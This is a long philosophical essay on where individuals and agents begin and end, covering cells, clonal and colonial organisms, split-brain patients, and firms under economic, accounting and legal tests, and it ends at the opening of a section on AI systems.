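Montévil and Mossio give a different account of cells in a body. A single cell in a blood vessel wall has a negligible effect on blood flow, and only many cells together form a tube. The constraints that maintain the body therefore belong to tissues and organs, while each cell keeps its own closed organisation. On this account, cells that are coupled together form a larger unit and remain units themselves.

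For cells that depend on each other directly, Montévil and Mossio suggest counting the dependencies between constraints inside a small volume that starts within one cell and gradually expands. If the total goes 3, 8, 15, 15, 15, 18, 23, 30, it stops rising at the edge of the first cell and rises again inside the second, so there are two units even if each needs the other. Nobody has to decide in advance how much mutual dependence would be too much for the cells to count as separate. However, the procedure requires a rough idea of where the cells are, and Montévil and Mossio illustrate it only with a toy example.

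I would expect gap junctions to lower the peaks without removing them.

 Gap junctions add dependencies that span both cells, but each cell still has its own ribosomes, enzymes and membrane.

### Does an agent have to make itself?

Mossio and Bich give the best case that self-maintenance gives an organism a goal of its own. An organism's activity helps to maintain the conditions for its own existence, so some results are good or bad for the organism itself. If an animal's heart stops pumping, the whole animal, including the heart, soon breaks down. A thermostat, by contrast, works the same way whether or not its target temperature range suits anyone. Their account also answers the problem McGregor and colleagues raised, that an observer can find some goal to fit any behaviour, because self-maintenance determines one goal regardless of the observer.

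One argument against defining agents by self-production is that an agent can rely on others for its maintenance. A person with an artificial heart, on dialysis and fed through a tube relies on other people for much of hers, but she may choose as carefully as ever. Replacing more of her body with manufactured parts would make her less self-producing without obviously making her less of an agent. Some agents also act against their own survival. A honey bee that stings a mammal usually dies, and the sting protects the hive. Defenders of self-production can say that the hive is the system that maintains itself, but then the bee's action belongs to the hive, which is hard to accept for anyone who thinks the bee is an agent too.

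Self-production doesn't clearly imply agency either. Mossio and Bich point out that Maturana and Varela themselves regarded autopoietic systems as having no goals.

If an agent is a system that chooses actions for their effects, the case against requiring it to produce itself is stronger, because a system can choose this way whoever made its parts. Self-production is more useful for deciding whose goals an action serves. A thermostat and a bacterium may both respond to a change in their surroundings, but the thermostat's response keeps the householder warm, while the bacterium's helps keep the bacterium itself alive.

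## Organisms: colonies, clones, symbionts and divided brains

Many organisms have no boundary as clear as a cell's membrane. A small piece of an oak can often grow into a whole tree, so perhaps the bud or shoot is the real individual and the tree is a population of them. In *Philosophy of Biology*, Godfrey-Smith (2018) traces such puzzles to botanists of the late 18th and early 19th centuries. Corals and other marine animals soon raised more of them.

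Biologists can't leave the question open, because natural selection depends on which individuals leave more offspring, so they have to be able to count both. Olson (2021) points out that an organism spreads its genes, in the evolutionary sense, only by producing more organisms, not by growing more cells. Suppose a strawberry plant sends out runners that root as nine new plants, while its neighbour's seeds grow into three. The first plant has nine offspring to its neighbour's three if every rooted plant is an individual, but none if runners are only growth.

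### Four criteria

*The Problem of Biological Individuality* (Clarke 2010) lists 13 definitions of a biological individual that researchers have seriously defended. Clarke applied six of them to a puppy, a bacterium, a lobster's claw, an aspen grove, a honeybee colony and a Portuguese man o' war. Only the puppy met all six. The claw met two, because it has clear edges and seems well designed for what it does, though hardly anyone today would call it an individual.

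The biologist T. H. Huxley proposed in 1852 that an individual animal is everything that grows from a single egg. Under this definition, the strawberry runners are clearly growth of the same individual. But identical twins are also one individual, and a male honeybee has no obvious place because he develops from an unfertilised egg.

Thomas Pradeu, a philosopher of biology, uses the immune system to decide what belongs to an organism. The immune system attacks some cancer cells, which share the body's genes, and tolerates a fetus and many microbes, which are genetically different. This conflicts with an older theory that it attacks whatever is genetically foreign. Pradeu argues that immune receptors interact constantly with molecules on the surrounding cells and respond when the pattern of interaction is suddenly broken. The organism is then everything that has a continuous pattern of interaction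 with these receptors, including the tolerated microbes. One drawback is that a parasite that has evolved to avoid detection would seem to be part of its host.

Godfrey-Smith asks whether a collection of parts reproduces as a whole, so that natural selection can act on it as a unit. In a 2009 book he rated such collections on three features, each of which is a matter of degree:

- a *bottleneck*, meaning that each new generation starts very small, ideally as one cell, so that a single mutation can reach every part of the new organism
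- a *germ line*, meaning that only some parts reproduce, which leaves the others little to gain by competing
- integration, meaning that the parts depend on one another and divide up the work

David Queller and Joan Strassmann (2009) define an organism as the largest unit whose parts cooperate closely and have almost no conflict. The definition allows for some conflict because some always remains, even among the genes of one animal. The parts must actually cooperate, so a clone of aphids doesn't qualify as an organism. Its members don't help one another, even though they are genetically identical and would benefit greatly from doing so.

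### Pando, the man o' war, a beehive and a gut

Pando is a stand of quaking aspen in Utah whose trees are stems of a single clone. Michael Grant and colleagues estimated in 1992 that it had about 47,000 stems, covered 43 hectares and weighed 6 million kilograms. Jennifer DeWoody and colleagues supported the single-clone claim with DNA evidence in 2008. Pando is therefore one individual by Huxley's criterion.

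The other three criteria give it less support. Trees respond to attack partly by releasing chemicals into the air. These reach any plant nearby, related or not, so Clarke couldn't use immune responses to say where a grove ends. Aspens have no separate germ line, and a new stem grows from a many-celled root rather than from one cell. Pando also has three copies of each chromosome instead of two, which usually makes a plant nearly sterile. It has survived and spread without leaving many offspring. The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard argues that selection can work through survival alone, so he would count this as evolutionary success. But having few offspring makes Pando a weak case of something that reproduces as a whole.

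Cooperation among the stems is also patchy. Neighbouring aspens can share nutrients through their roots, but Clarke notes that animals and subsidence tend to break up the roots of older groves. Stems that no longer share roots are much like the aphids.

The Portuguese man o' war looks like a jellyfish, with a gas-filled float and tentacles that can reach about 30 metres. It consists of many *zooids*, small bodies that each have their own nervous system and specialise in catching prey, digesting it or reproducing. Biologists usually call it a colony, mainly because each zooid corresponds to a whole animal in related species. Clarke finds this a poor reason because it would also make each cell in a human body an individual. All the zooids descend from one fertilised egg, some specialise in reproduction, and none could do the work of the others. The man o' war counts as one individual on all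 four criteria, although Clarke is hesitant about the egg criterion because the embryo splits into several units that then multiply by cloning.

A honeybee colony contains thousands of bees, each from a separate egg, so it fails Huxley's test. Whether it has a common immune response depends on how loosely one uses the term. Bees recognise members of their own colony and clear foreign matter out of the hive, which Clarke suggests might be enough. The risk in using acceptance to mark the limits of an individual is that a vast population could then qualify as one. Tatiana Giraud and colleagues reported in 2002 that Argentine ants in southern Europe accept one another across a "supercolony" that stretches some 6,000 kilometres from Italy to the Atlantic coast of Spain.

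The beehive does better as a unit of selection. The queen lays nearly all the eggs, so the colony has something like a germ line. But its bottleneck is much wider than one cell, because a colony reproduces when a queen leaves with a swarm of workers.

Cooperation in the hive is close, but there is also some conflict, which can be worked out from the bees' family tree. Workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs that become males. The chance that a male carries any given gene of a particular worker is 0.5 if he is her son and 0.25 if he is her brother, the queen's son. For the son of a full sister it is 0.375, and for the son of a half-sister it is 0.125. If the queen has mated equally with ten males, only a tenth of the other workers are full sisters, so the average for another worker's son is

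0.1 × 0.375 + 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.15

A worker therefore passes on the most genes if she lays eggs herself, and the next most if the queen does. This gives her a reason both to lay and to destroy other workers' eggs, and bees do both. Kirk Visscher estimated in the 1990s that workers lay about 7 per cent of a colony's male eggs, but he had found earlier that only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son, because other workers eat most of the eggs that workers lay. If the queen had mated only once, a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons would be 0.375, and workers would gain by leaving one another's eggs alone.

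Conflict also remains in other insect societies. Bourke (2023) gives the replacement of a founding queen as a main example in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*.

An animal and its gut microbes are the hardest of the four cases. Ron Sender and colleagues estimated in 2016 that a typical man has about 30 trillion human cells and 38 trillion bacteria, with most of the bacteria in the colon. The human cells and the bacteria don't all come from one egg. Under Pradeu's criterion, every microbe that the immune system tolerates is part of the individual, so a person is an individual made up of many species. The combination is a weak unit of selection, because a baby gets some microbes from its mother and others from the people and food around it.

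Inheritance matters because it can align the partners' interests. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. They now pass to the next generation only inside the host's cells, usually through the mother, so unlike many gut bacteria, they can't gain by ruining their host and moving to another. Still, Queller and Strassmann's definition doesn't require the partners to inherit one another, as *Some theoretical insights into the hologenome theory of evolution* (2018) points out, so a helpful microbe could qualify however it arrived. Whether partners count as one organism may also depend on circumstances. A bacterium that is useful in the gut can be deadly in the blood, and *Contextual organismality* (2016) objects to giving any group one fixed place on a scale of cooperation and conflict.

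| Candidate | Size | One egg | Common immune response | Unit of selection | High cooperation, low conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pando | 43 hectares, about 47,000 stems | Yes | Unclear | Weakly | Only where stems share roots |
| Portuguese man o' war | Tentacles up to about 30 metres | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honeybee colony | Thousands of bees | No | Unclear | Mostly | Mostly |
| Person with gut microbes | 30 trillion human cells, 38 trillion bacteria | No | Yes, for tolerated microbes | No | Depends on the microbe |

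Clarke argues that inconsistent criteria can't all be right, since biologists who use different ones will make different predictions about evolution. That holds if everyone is trying to count the same units for the same purpose, but Pradeu's criterion may suit a surgeon who wants to know whether a body will reject a graft, even if it is useless for counting offspring.

### One individual without one agent

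None of these criteria requires an individual to choose actions for their effects. Clarke left autonomy, including the idea of an individual as an agent, off her list because researchers don't agree on what autonomy is or how to measure it.

Pando, an aspen clone, is the clearest case of an individual that doesn't act as a single agent. If deer eat the young shoots at one edge, a stem half a kilometre away probably can't detect it. Each stem adjusts to its own light and water, and perhaps to its neighbours'. The stems share an origin but are too far apart causally to pursue anything together. A clone of aphids spread across several plants is even less like one agent.

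The honeybee colony is the reverse case, because it is many individuals by Huxley's criterion but sometimes makes a single choice. Thomas Seeley and Susannah Buhrman (2001) took swarms to an island with almost no natural nesting places and offered each swarm five boxes. Four held 15 litres, which is too small for a colony to store enough honey for the winter, and one held 40. The swarms chose the large box in four trials out of five. A swarm that picked at random would do that well less than 1 per cent of the time. Scouts dance longer for better sites, which sends more scouts there, and the swarm leaves once enough of them have gathered at one site, so no bee has to compare all the boxes. The choice depends on how well each box would serve the colony, which is good evidence of agency and fits Mann's view of the hive as the main agent.

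### Adding causal distance inside a skull

The aspen and bee examples start with separate stems or bodies. Split-brain surgery comes close to the opposite, taking one agent and moving its parts further apart. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, a bundle of some 200 million nerve fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. The hemispheres still share a body and the deeper parts of the brain, but signals between them have to take longer or narrower routes.

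Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga began testing such "split-brain" patients in the 1960s. Each hemisphere sees the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people only the left hemisphere can speak. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a classic result. An experimenter flashes the word "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient says he saw "dog", but his left hand draws a fire. He never reports a hot dog, which would require both words.

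The hemispheres can also communicate through the outside world. In *Split-Brain*, a review with authors on both sides of the debate, de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) describe an experiment in which MacKay and MacKay flashed a digit to the right hemisphere of a patient called Joe. Joe guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down to show whether the digit was higher or lower than his guess, until he got it right. This looks like two agents playing a game, but de Haan and colleagues suggest that Joe knew the digit and needed help only in saying it.

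Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, challenged the textbook account with extensive tests of two patients whose corpus callosum was completely cut. As expected, the patients couldn't compare pictures on opposite sides of the visual field. But they could report when something appeared anywhere in the field, where it was and often what it was. Answering with the left hand, the right hand or in words made no difference, even when they were confident of the answer. Pinto and colleagues inferred that the operation divides perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

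Both patients also said that they saw the whole visual field, controlled their whole body and felt as unified as before. The blogger Neuroskeptic, in *Split Brain, Undivided Consciousness?*, advises treating these reports with caution. The speaking hemisphere produces them, so a second agent that couldn't speak would have had no chance to disagree.

De Haan and colleagues describe three ways a split brain might still produce unified behaviour. Signals may cross through deeper connections that surgeons leave intact. Each hemisphere also has some control over the arm on its own side. Finally, one hemisphere may signal to the other through tiny movements of the eyes or face, known as cross-cueing. If cross-cueing explains the unified behaviour, the two hemispheres may be separate agents that have learned to cooperate.

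### A centimetre of fibres

Bekir and colleagues tested four patients from a new group. Surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum in three of them, NR, TJ and LJ. In the fourth, BT, they left about a centimetre intact at the back, in a region called the splenium. In one test, an experimenter touched a finger of a blindfolded patient, who had to point out the same finger on that hand or the matching finger on the other. In another, the patient had to say how many fingers the experimenter held up on the left side of the visual field.

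| Patient | Fibres left | Touch, same hand | Touch, other hand | Fingers counted on the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | About 1 cm | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 4 |
| NR | None | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 5 |
| TJ | None | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| LJ | None | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | Not tested |

If the touches fell equally often on the four fingers tested, TJ's answers on the touched hand carried 2 bits about which finger was touched. Her answers on the opposite hand carried about 0.06 bits, assuming her errors fell evenly on the three wrong fingers. Guessing could easily produce that much. When the experimenter put an object in her left hand, she said she felt nothing there, although the same hand had located every touch.

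These results support the classic account, and Bekir and colleagues suggest that cross-cueing may explain what Pinto and colleagues saw. The evidence isn't decisive, because some scores rest on only three or four trials, and the patients answered the visual test only in words, so it couldn't show whether their left hands would have done better. NR also followed spoken instructions about equally well with either hand, despite the complete cut. Time since surgery may matter too. Bekir and colleagues tested the three patients with complete cuts between six months and three years after surgery, whereas Pinto's patients had lived with theirs for decades and may have developed other routes between the hemispheres.

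The imaging results are clearer. Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, scanned patients from the same group to see which brain regions had coordinated activity. The study compared four patients with complete cuts and two with partial cuts to 100 healthy adults, according to Petrova (2025) in *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*. After a complete cut, activity in the two hemispheres was much less coordinated, and networks that normally span the brain were mostly confined to one side. The scans of both patients with partial cuts looked almost like those of the healthy adults, although one had kept 62 per cent of the corpus callosum and the other, BT, had kept only about 10 per cent.

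Causal distance in the brain therefore doesn't grow in proportion to the number of fibres cut. If the fibres were evenly spaced, BT would have about 20 million left, far more than anyone needs to signal which of five fingers an experimenter touched. Harder tasks might still reveal a loss. His recovery may also have taken years. The researchers first tested him almost six years after his operation, and other patients with only the splenium left showed some deficits within months of theirs.

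### How many agents?

Those who think a complete cut creates two agents point out that each hemisphere can perceive something and direct a hand in response without the other having the information. Integrated information theory also leads to a count of two. In the simplified model in *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), cutting the connections between the hemispheres replaces one highly integrated whole with two smaller ones. A larger whole that includes both hemispheres and their shared inputs remains, but with much less integrated information (Φ).

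Pinto's side infers that a split-brain patient is one agent who receives two streams of information that no longer combine. De Haan and colleagues compare this to watching a film with the sound out of sync. This view fits what they call common ground, that patients behave quite ordinarily in daily life. *Visual integration across fixation* (2023) adds that a split-brain patient failed to combine images across the midline automatically but could still do so deliberately.

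The imaging studies don't show how many agents there are, but they narrow the question to complete cuts of the corpus callosum. Michael Miller, one of the researchers, told Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*, that a critical section at the back may be all that unified consciousness needs. The 2020 review concluded that the evidence couldn't yet show whether there is one conscious agent or two. It also treated an intermediate answer as a serious possibility, such as two agents that share some experiences and decisions but not others.

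Most of this dispute concerns consciousness, but an agent in the sense used here only has to choose actions for their effects. Treating TJ as one agent is probably enough to predict how she will cross a road. It works badly for predicting what her left hand will do in the laboratory. When the experimenter asked for a gesture in words, her left hand made the correct one in only 4 of 12 trials, but when she could copy the gesture, it did so in 9 of 9.

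De Haan and colleagues propose a more direct test. A patient would freely choose one of four options and imagine a matching activity, while a scanner read the choice from each hemisphere separately. Two agents choosing independently and at random would agree in a quarter of trials, while a single agent would produce matching readings nearly every time. But the hemispheres have shared a lifetime and may have the same preferences. If both favoured the same option, each picking it 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent, two independent agents would agree in 52 per cent of trials (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²). The researchers would therefore need to measure each hemisphere's preferences first, then look for more agreement than those preferences predict.

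## Firms: economic, legal and group-agency tests

A firm has no physical boundary like a body's skin. Most of its employees leave each evening, and some of its closest ties may be to other firms. Economists, accountants and judges have proposed ways to decide where a firm ends, and they disagree partly because they need the answer for different purposes. Philosophers have taken up the further question of whether a firm is also an agent.

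### Orders instead of prices

Prices coordinate much of an economy. If pay rises in one trade, workers move into it from others. But a worker who moves between departments of a factory usually does so because a manager told him to. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, took the mark of a firm to be that someone's directions replace prices inside it.

Coase argues that firms exist because using a market has costs. Buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. An employee signs a single contract, agreeing to follow orders within certain limits. Directing people has costs too, and these rise as a manager takes on more. A firm should therefore grow until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as buying on the market or leaving the work to another firm.

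Suppose a bicycle maker needs eight parts, which cost the same to produce whoever makes them. (The numbers here are invented.) Buying any part adds $5 per bicycle in searching, bargaining and checking. Making the first part in her own workshop adds $1 in organising costs, the second $2, the third $3 and so on. She should make four parts and buy three, and the fifth costs the same either way. If the government puts a sales tax of $2 on each purchased part, she should make six. Coase also used a sales tax as an example, because it falls on exchanges between firms but not on the same work done inside one.

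He also admitted that there is no sharp line between a firm and a market, because direction comes in degrees. In the Lancashire cotton industry of his time, a weaver could rent power and space in a workshop, get looms and yarn on credit, and work under the same roof as others without having a boss.

### Who owns the machines

Coase's account doesn't explain why an employee should be easier to deal with than a supplier, since both look after their own interests. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) points out that a buyer could always purchase its supplier, keep the old owner on as manager, and pay him the whole profit of his former business. He would then seem to have the same incentives as before, so it is unclear how a merger could ever make things worse, or what stops firms from growing without limit.

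Grossman and Hart's answer depends on who owns the assets. No contract can cover everything that might happen, and the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open. They call this power the *residual rights of control*. For example, a publisher orders a certain number of copies of a book from a printer, and the book sells unexpectedly well. If the contract doesn't mention a second printing, whoever owns the press decides whether to print more copies and can charge extra for agreeing.

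On this view, a firm consists of the assets it owns or controls. When a buyer merges with its supplier, the buyer gains control and the supplier's manager loses it. The buyer can't credibly promise never to interfere, so the manager has less reason to work on improvements, because he may not benefit from them.

The same person can be inside the firm under one definition and outside it under the other. Grossman and Hart discuss insurance agents, who may be employees or independent, and distinguish the two cases by who owns the client list. If the insurer owned the list and every other important asset that an independent agent used, Grossman and Hart would call it as integrated as an insurer that employed its agents. Coase would also ask whether the insurer could tell the agent what to do.

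### Make or buy: a worked case

Ownership matters most when an asset is *specific*, meaning worth much more in one trading relationship than anywhere else. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian (1978) and Oliver Williamson (1979) argued that such assets create a risk of *holdup*, in which one side waits until the other has invested and then demands better terms.

Suppose a soup company needs cans of an unusual shape, and a machine to make them costs $120,000 but would be worth only $40,000 to anyone else. Over its life, the machine would produce cans worth $180,000 to the company after running costs, so building it would create a gain of $60,000.

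Once an outside supplier has built the machine, however, the soup company can threaten to leave. Trading with each other is worth $140,000 more than the supplier's next best use of the machine, and the two bargain over that difference. If they split it equally, the supplier gets $70,000 on top of the $40,000 it could get from the next best use, for a total of $110,000. That is less than the machine cost, so a supplier who foresees the bargaining won't build it.

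The soup company could buy the machine and hire a manager to run it. But suppose an employee would miss $30,000 of savings that an independent owner would find. Alternatively, the company and its supplier could spend $20,000 to write and enforce a long-term contract that guarantees the supplier a fair price.

| Arrangement | What happens | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|
| Buy, with no long-term contract | The supplier doesn't build | $0 |
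| Make | $150,000 of value for $120,000 | $30,000 |
| Buy, with a long-term contract | $180,000 of value for $120,000, less $20,000 | $40,000 |

The contract is the best choice here, but if the contract cost more than $30,000, the soup company should make its own cans. The firm's boundary therefore depends on both the machine and how well lawyers can write contracts.

Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, describes a fourth arrangement. When he asked American businessmen about this risk as a student in 1932, they told him that contracts could deal with it, for instance by having the customer buy the special equipment and leave it in the supplier's plant. On Grossman and Hart's definition, the customer's firm would then include a machine inside another company's factory.

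### General Motors and Fisher Body

The standard example of a holdup is Fisher Body, a Detroit maker of car bodies run by six brothers. In 1919 General Motors bought 60 per cent of its shares and agreed to buy substantially all of GM's closed bodies (those with a fixed roof) from Fisher for ten years, at cost plus 17.6 per cent. General Motors bought the remaining 40 per cent of the shares in 1926.

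Klein, Crawford and Alchian explained the merger as an escape from a holdup. In their account, demand for closed cars rose sharply after 1919, and Fisher used the contract to exploit General Motors by refusing to build its plants near the assembly plants. Klein later added that Fisher used too much labour because it earned 17.6 cents on top of each dollar it spent on wages.

Coase compared this story with the records and found that Fisher had built plants next to General Motors' own in Pontiac and St Louis in 1922, and in Flint, Lansing and several other cities in 1923. He thought it ludicrous that the Fisher brothers would have cheated General Motors while holding some of its most senior posts. He also pointed to A. O. Smith, which made car frames in Milwaukee, hundreds of miles away, with equipment largely specific to General Motors. Simon identifies the blocks of a nearly decomposable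 system by the strength of their ties, and by that test A. O. Smith might have looked like a division of General Motors. Yet the two companies worked together for decades without merging.

Brooks (2020), in *The holdup game*, finds no evidence for the charge of wasteful production either, and some evidence that Fisher was unusually efficient. Brooks had worked on the case as Coase's research assistant and so may not be neutral, but Klein came to accept the main point about the plants' locations. Klein (2000), in *Fisher—General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, counts 14 assembly plants that Fisher built or bought between 1919 and 1924, 12 of them near General Motors factories.

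Klein now placed the holdup in 1925 and 1926, when Fisher's sales of closed bodies to General Motors roughly tripled. General Motors wanted a large new body plant in Flint, beside its Buick factory. The brothers preferred to expand in Detroit and ship the bodies 57 miles, charging General Motors the cost of transport plus the 17.6 per cent. Alfred Sloan, the president of General Motors, later testified that buying the rest of Fisher had been "a must". An executive also told Coase in 1932 that the merger was meant to put body plants next to assembly plants. Within about a year of the merger, General Motors had opened the Flint plant and closed the one in Detroit.

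This is better evidence than the original story, but it doesn't show that Fisher was exploiting anyone. Fisher supplied other carmakers from Detroit, and its contract with General Motors had only four years to run. Brooks points out that its minority shareholders would have objected to a move that mainly helped General Motors, unless someone compensated them. Coase called the episode a normal business dispute. Sloan also gave his testimony in 1952 and 1953, as a witness in an antitrust case about events more than 25 years earlier.

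Klein's later account, *Asset specificity and holdups* (2009), dates a first holdup to 1922. General Motors asked Fisher for smaller plants beside General Motors' own, which the contract didn't cover, and Fisher agreed only after General Motors promised half of the extra capital. The price formula stayed the same. In an invented example, Fisher earns $17.60 on a body with $100 of costs, and has invested $176 for each body it makes in a year. Its return is 10 per cent before overheads. If General Motors puts up half the capital, the same $17.60 is a 20 per cent return on Fisher's share.

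Part of the remaining disagreement is about the meaning of "holdup". Coase compared opportunism to fraud. Klein's definition doesn't require deception, only that one side uses an unforeseen gap in the contract to get a larger share. Much hard bargaining would count under that definition. Klein has also changed the date of the holdup twice, so the case is weak support for the theory, though he cites other studies in which firms with more specific investments were more likely to merge.

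Other researchers doubt that the contract was the cause at all. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, say that GM and Fisher trusted each other before the merger. Goldberg (2008), in *Lawyers asleep at the wheel?*, argues that the 1919 contract wasn't legally enforceable because Fisher had not really promised anything. Klein (2008), in *The enforceability of the GM–Fisher Body contract*, replies that both companies behaved as if the contract were binding.

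According to Freeland (2000), General Motors first invested in Fisher Body mainly to gain the Fisher brothers' skills, and the brothers successfully held up General Motors only after they had become its employees. If so, this is a problem for anyone who defines a firm by its assets, because General Motors could buy every press and building that Fisher Body owned and the brothers could still threaten to leave.

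### Accountants and judges

The date Fisher Body became part of General Motors also depends on the test. General Motors owned most of the shares from 1919, but until October 1924 it had to leave them in a trust whose four trustees, two from each side, could act only unanimously. It did not own the whole business until 1926.

Accountants have a rule for such cases. Under IFRS 10, an international standard issued in 2011, a parent company has to combine another company's accounts with its own if it controls that company. Control has three elements:

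- power over the company, meaning rights that let the parent direct the activities that most affect its returns
- exposure to returns that vary with how well the company does
- the ability to use the power to affect those returns

In 1920 General Motors had the exposure but not the power, so under this standard Fisher Body would probably have counted as separate. It would probably have joined General Motors' group when the trust ended, nearly two years before the merger. An investor can also have power without a majority of votes. In one of the standard's examples, an investor with 48 per cent has power because thousands of unconnected shareholders hold the rest, none with more than 1 per cent.

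European competition law applies to "undertakings", and one undertaking can include several companies. The European Commission fined a Dutch parent company and four of its subsidiaries about €21 million for taking part in a cartel in choline chloride, an animal feed additive. The parent objected that its subsidiaries set their own commercial policy, but the European Court of Justice upheld the parent's liability in *Akzo Nobel* (2009). A parent is liable for a subsidiary's conduct if it exercises *decisive influence* over the subsidiary, so that the subsidiary doesn't decide independently how to act on the market. If the parent owns all the shares, the court presumes such influence unless the parent proves otherwise.

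American courts have reached a similar result on different grounds. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits conspiracies in restraint of trade, and a conspiracy requires at least two actors. In *Copperweld* (1984), a jury had found that a steel company conspired with its wholly owned subsidiary, Regal Tube, against a new competitor. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict five to three, reasoning that a parent and a wholly owned subsidiary have the same interests and that the parent can take full control whenever it likes. Regal had been a division of its previous owner, and the majority saw no reason why separate incorporation should turn one actor into two. The Court did not decide whether a parent can conspire with a subsidiary it only partly owns.

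In *American Needle* (2010), the group whose unity was in doubt was much larger. The teams of the National Football League had marketed their logos through a joint company since 1963. In 2000 they authorised it to grant exclusive licences, and it gave Reebok a ten-year exclusive licence to make hats for every team. American Needle, a hat maker that lost its own licence, sued. The teams argued that they were a single actor when licensing their logos, and so couldn't conspire with themselves.

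The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The 32 teams had separate owners and profits, and the New Orleans Saints and the Indianapolis Colts were potentially competing suppliers to a hat maker. Acting through a joint company didn't change that. But the Court left lower courts to decide whether the licence was reasonable, because football teams have to cooperate to play any games.

Both American decisions depend on whether the parts have separate interests, much as Queller and Strassmann's definition of an organism depends on low conflict. The European test gives more weight to who controls whom. An ordinary parent and its wholly owned subsidiary usually count as one actor under both tests, but as two under other parts of the law. Suppose, for example, that the subsidiary has fixed prices with a rival and has also failed to pay a supplier.

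| Question | Usual answer | Actors counted |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sales appear in the group's accounts? | The parent's and the subsidiary's together | One |
| Can the two conspire with each other under the Sherman Act? | No | One |
| Who is liable for a European cartel fine? | Both, unless the parent rebuts the presumption | One |
| Who owes the supplier? | Only the subsidiary | Two |

The last answer goes back to an 1896 House of Lords ruling that Aron Salomon, a bootmaker, was not liable for his failed company's debts, even though he held 20,001 of its 20,007 shares. The answers needn't contradict each other, because investors want to know what the parent controls, while a supplier can find out in advance which company it is dealing with and ask the parent for a guarantee.

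### When majorities contradict themselves

None of these tests shows that a firm is an agent. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents. In their account, an agent represents how things are, is motivated towards how things should be, and can act on both. One of their examples is a simple robot that finds fallen cylinders on a table and sets them upright. A company can meet these conditions if it has a settled way of forming judgements and goals and getting people to act on them.

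A firm's judgements also have to be reasonably consistent, and voting doesn't guarantee that. Suppose three directors are considering a new factory, which is worth building only if demand will grow (P) and the firm can borrow cheaply (Q).

| Director | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baker | Yes | No | No |
| Clark | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

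The board's majority votes are inconsistent even though each director's votes are consistent. The board has accepted that demand will grow and that the company can borrow cheaply, but has denied that both are true.

A different voting threshold doesn't help. Suppose the board has one rule for every question, which depends only on how many directors accept a proposition. Let f(k) be 1 if the board accepts a proposition that k directors accept, and 0 if it doesn't. If two directors accept a proposition, the third accepts its opposite. The board has to accept exactly one of the two, so f(1) and f(2) must differ. There are only two possibilities:

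- f(2) = 1 and f(1) = 0. The board accepts P and accepts Q, but rejects "P and Q".
- f(2) = 0 and f(1) = 1. The board rejects P and rejects Q, but accepts "P and Q".

Both are contradictory. List and Pettit proved a general version of this result in 2002. The board could avoid the contradiction by requiring unanimity, but then it would have no view on any of the three questions. It could also let Adams decide everything, but then the company's views would be hers.

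If the directors' opinions were independent coin tosses, the contradiction would arise in 6 of the 64 possible combinations, or about 9 per cent. For a very large board, the figure approaches 25 per cent. Real directors discuss things and often agree, so the contradiction may be rarer in practice. But a company answers many connected questions over the years, and a board that accepted P in January and Q in February may find in March that most of its members reject what follows from P and Q together.

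To stay consistent in such a case, the board has to hold at least one view that most directors reject. If it votes only on P and Q and accepts what follows, it will build the factory, although two of the three directors think one of the conditions fails. It could instead vote on the factory and then give up P or Q.

If the board votes only on P and on Q, the directors' opinions on "P and Q" don't by themselves determine the board's view of it. Suppose Baker and Clark each rejected both P and Q. The count on "P and Q" would still be one in favour and two against, but the board would now reject it. List and Pettit conclude that a group's views depend on its members' views taken together, not question by question. They therefore treat the group as an agent with a mind of its own, though they don't think that mind could differ unless its members thought or acted differently.

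### The reply that only members act

A critic can accept the arithmetic but deny the conclusion. Three people agree on a procedure and cast votes, and one of them signs the building contract. Once we have described what each person did and why, there seems to be nothing left for the company to do. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig defends a view of this kind. He argues that when a spokesperson makes an announcement for a company, she is the one who acts, and it counts as the company's announcement because other people have accepted her in that role.

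This reply is convincing for a firm with one owner who decides everything. It is less so for the board, because an observer who knew only that two of the three directors opposed the factory would predict the wrong decision. She also needs to know the procedure and what the board has already accepted, and both can outlast all three directors, as a harvester ant colony's habits outlast its workers. The critic can say that the new directors follow the old procedure for reasons of their own. That is true, but it doesn't make the company's goals and past judgements any less useful in explaining what the company does. By the definition of an agent used here, a company like this qualifies, and so do its directors. (The critic's reply also takes for granted that people make the decisions, which might not hold for a corporation run by AI systems.)

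English criminal law long came close to the critic's position on blame. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company. But a court could convict a company of manslaughter only if someone senior enough to count as its controlling mind was personally guilty. The prosecution collapsed in 1990 because the evidence didn't show that any one such person was guilty. Parliament changed the rule in 2007, and a British company can now be guilty of manslaughter because of how its senior managers, taken together, organised its work.

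## AI systems: modules, personas, copies and swarms

Judges deciding where a firm ends can at least start from people, who each have one body. AI systems offer no such starting point, because one program can run thousands of times at once and a single conversation can run on several computers.

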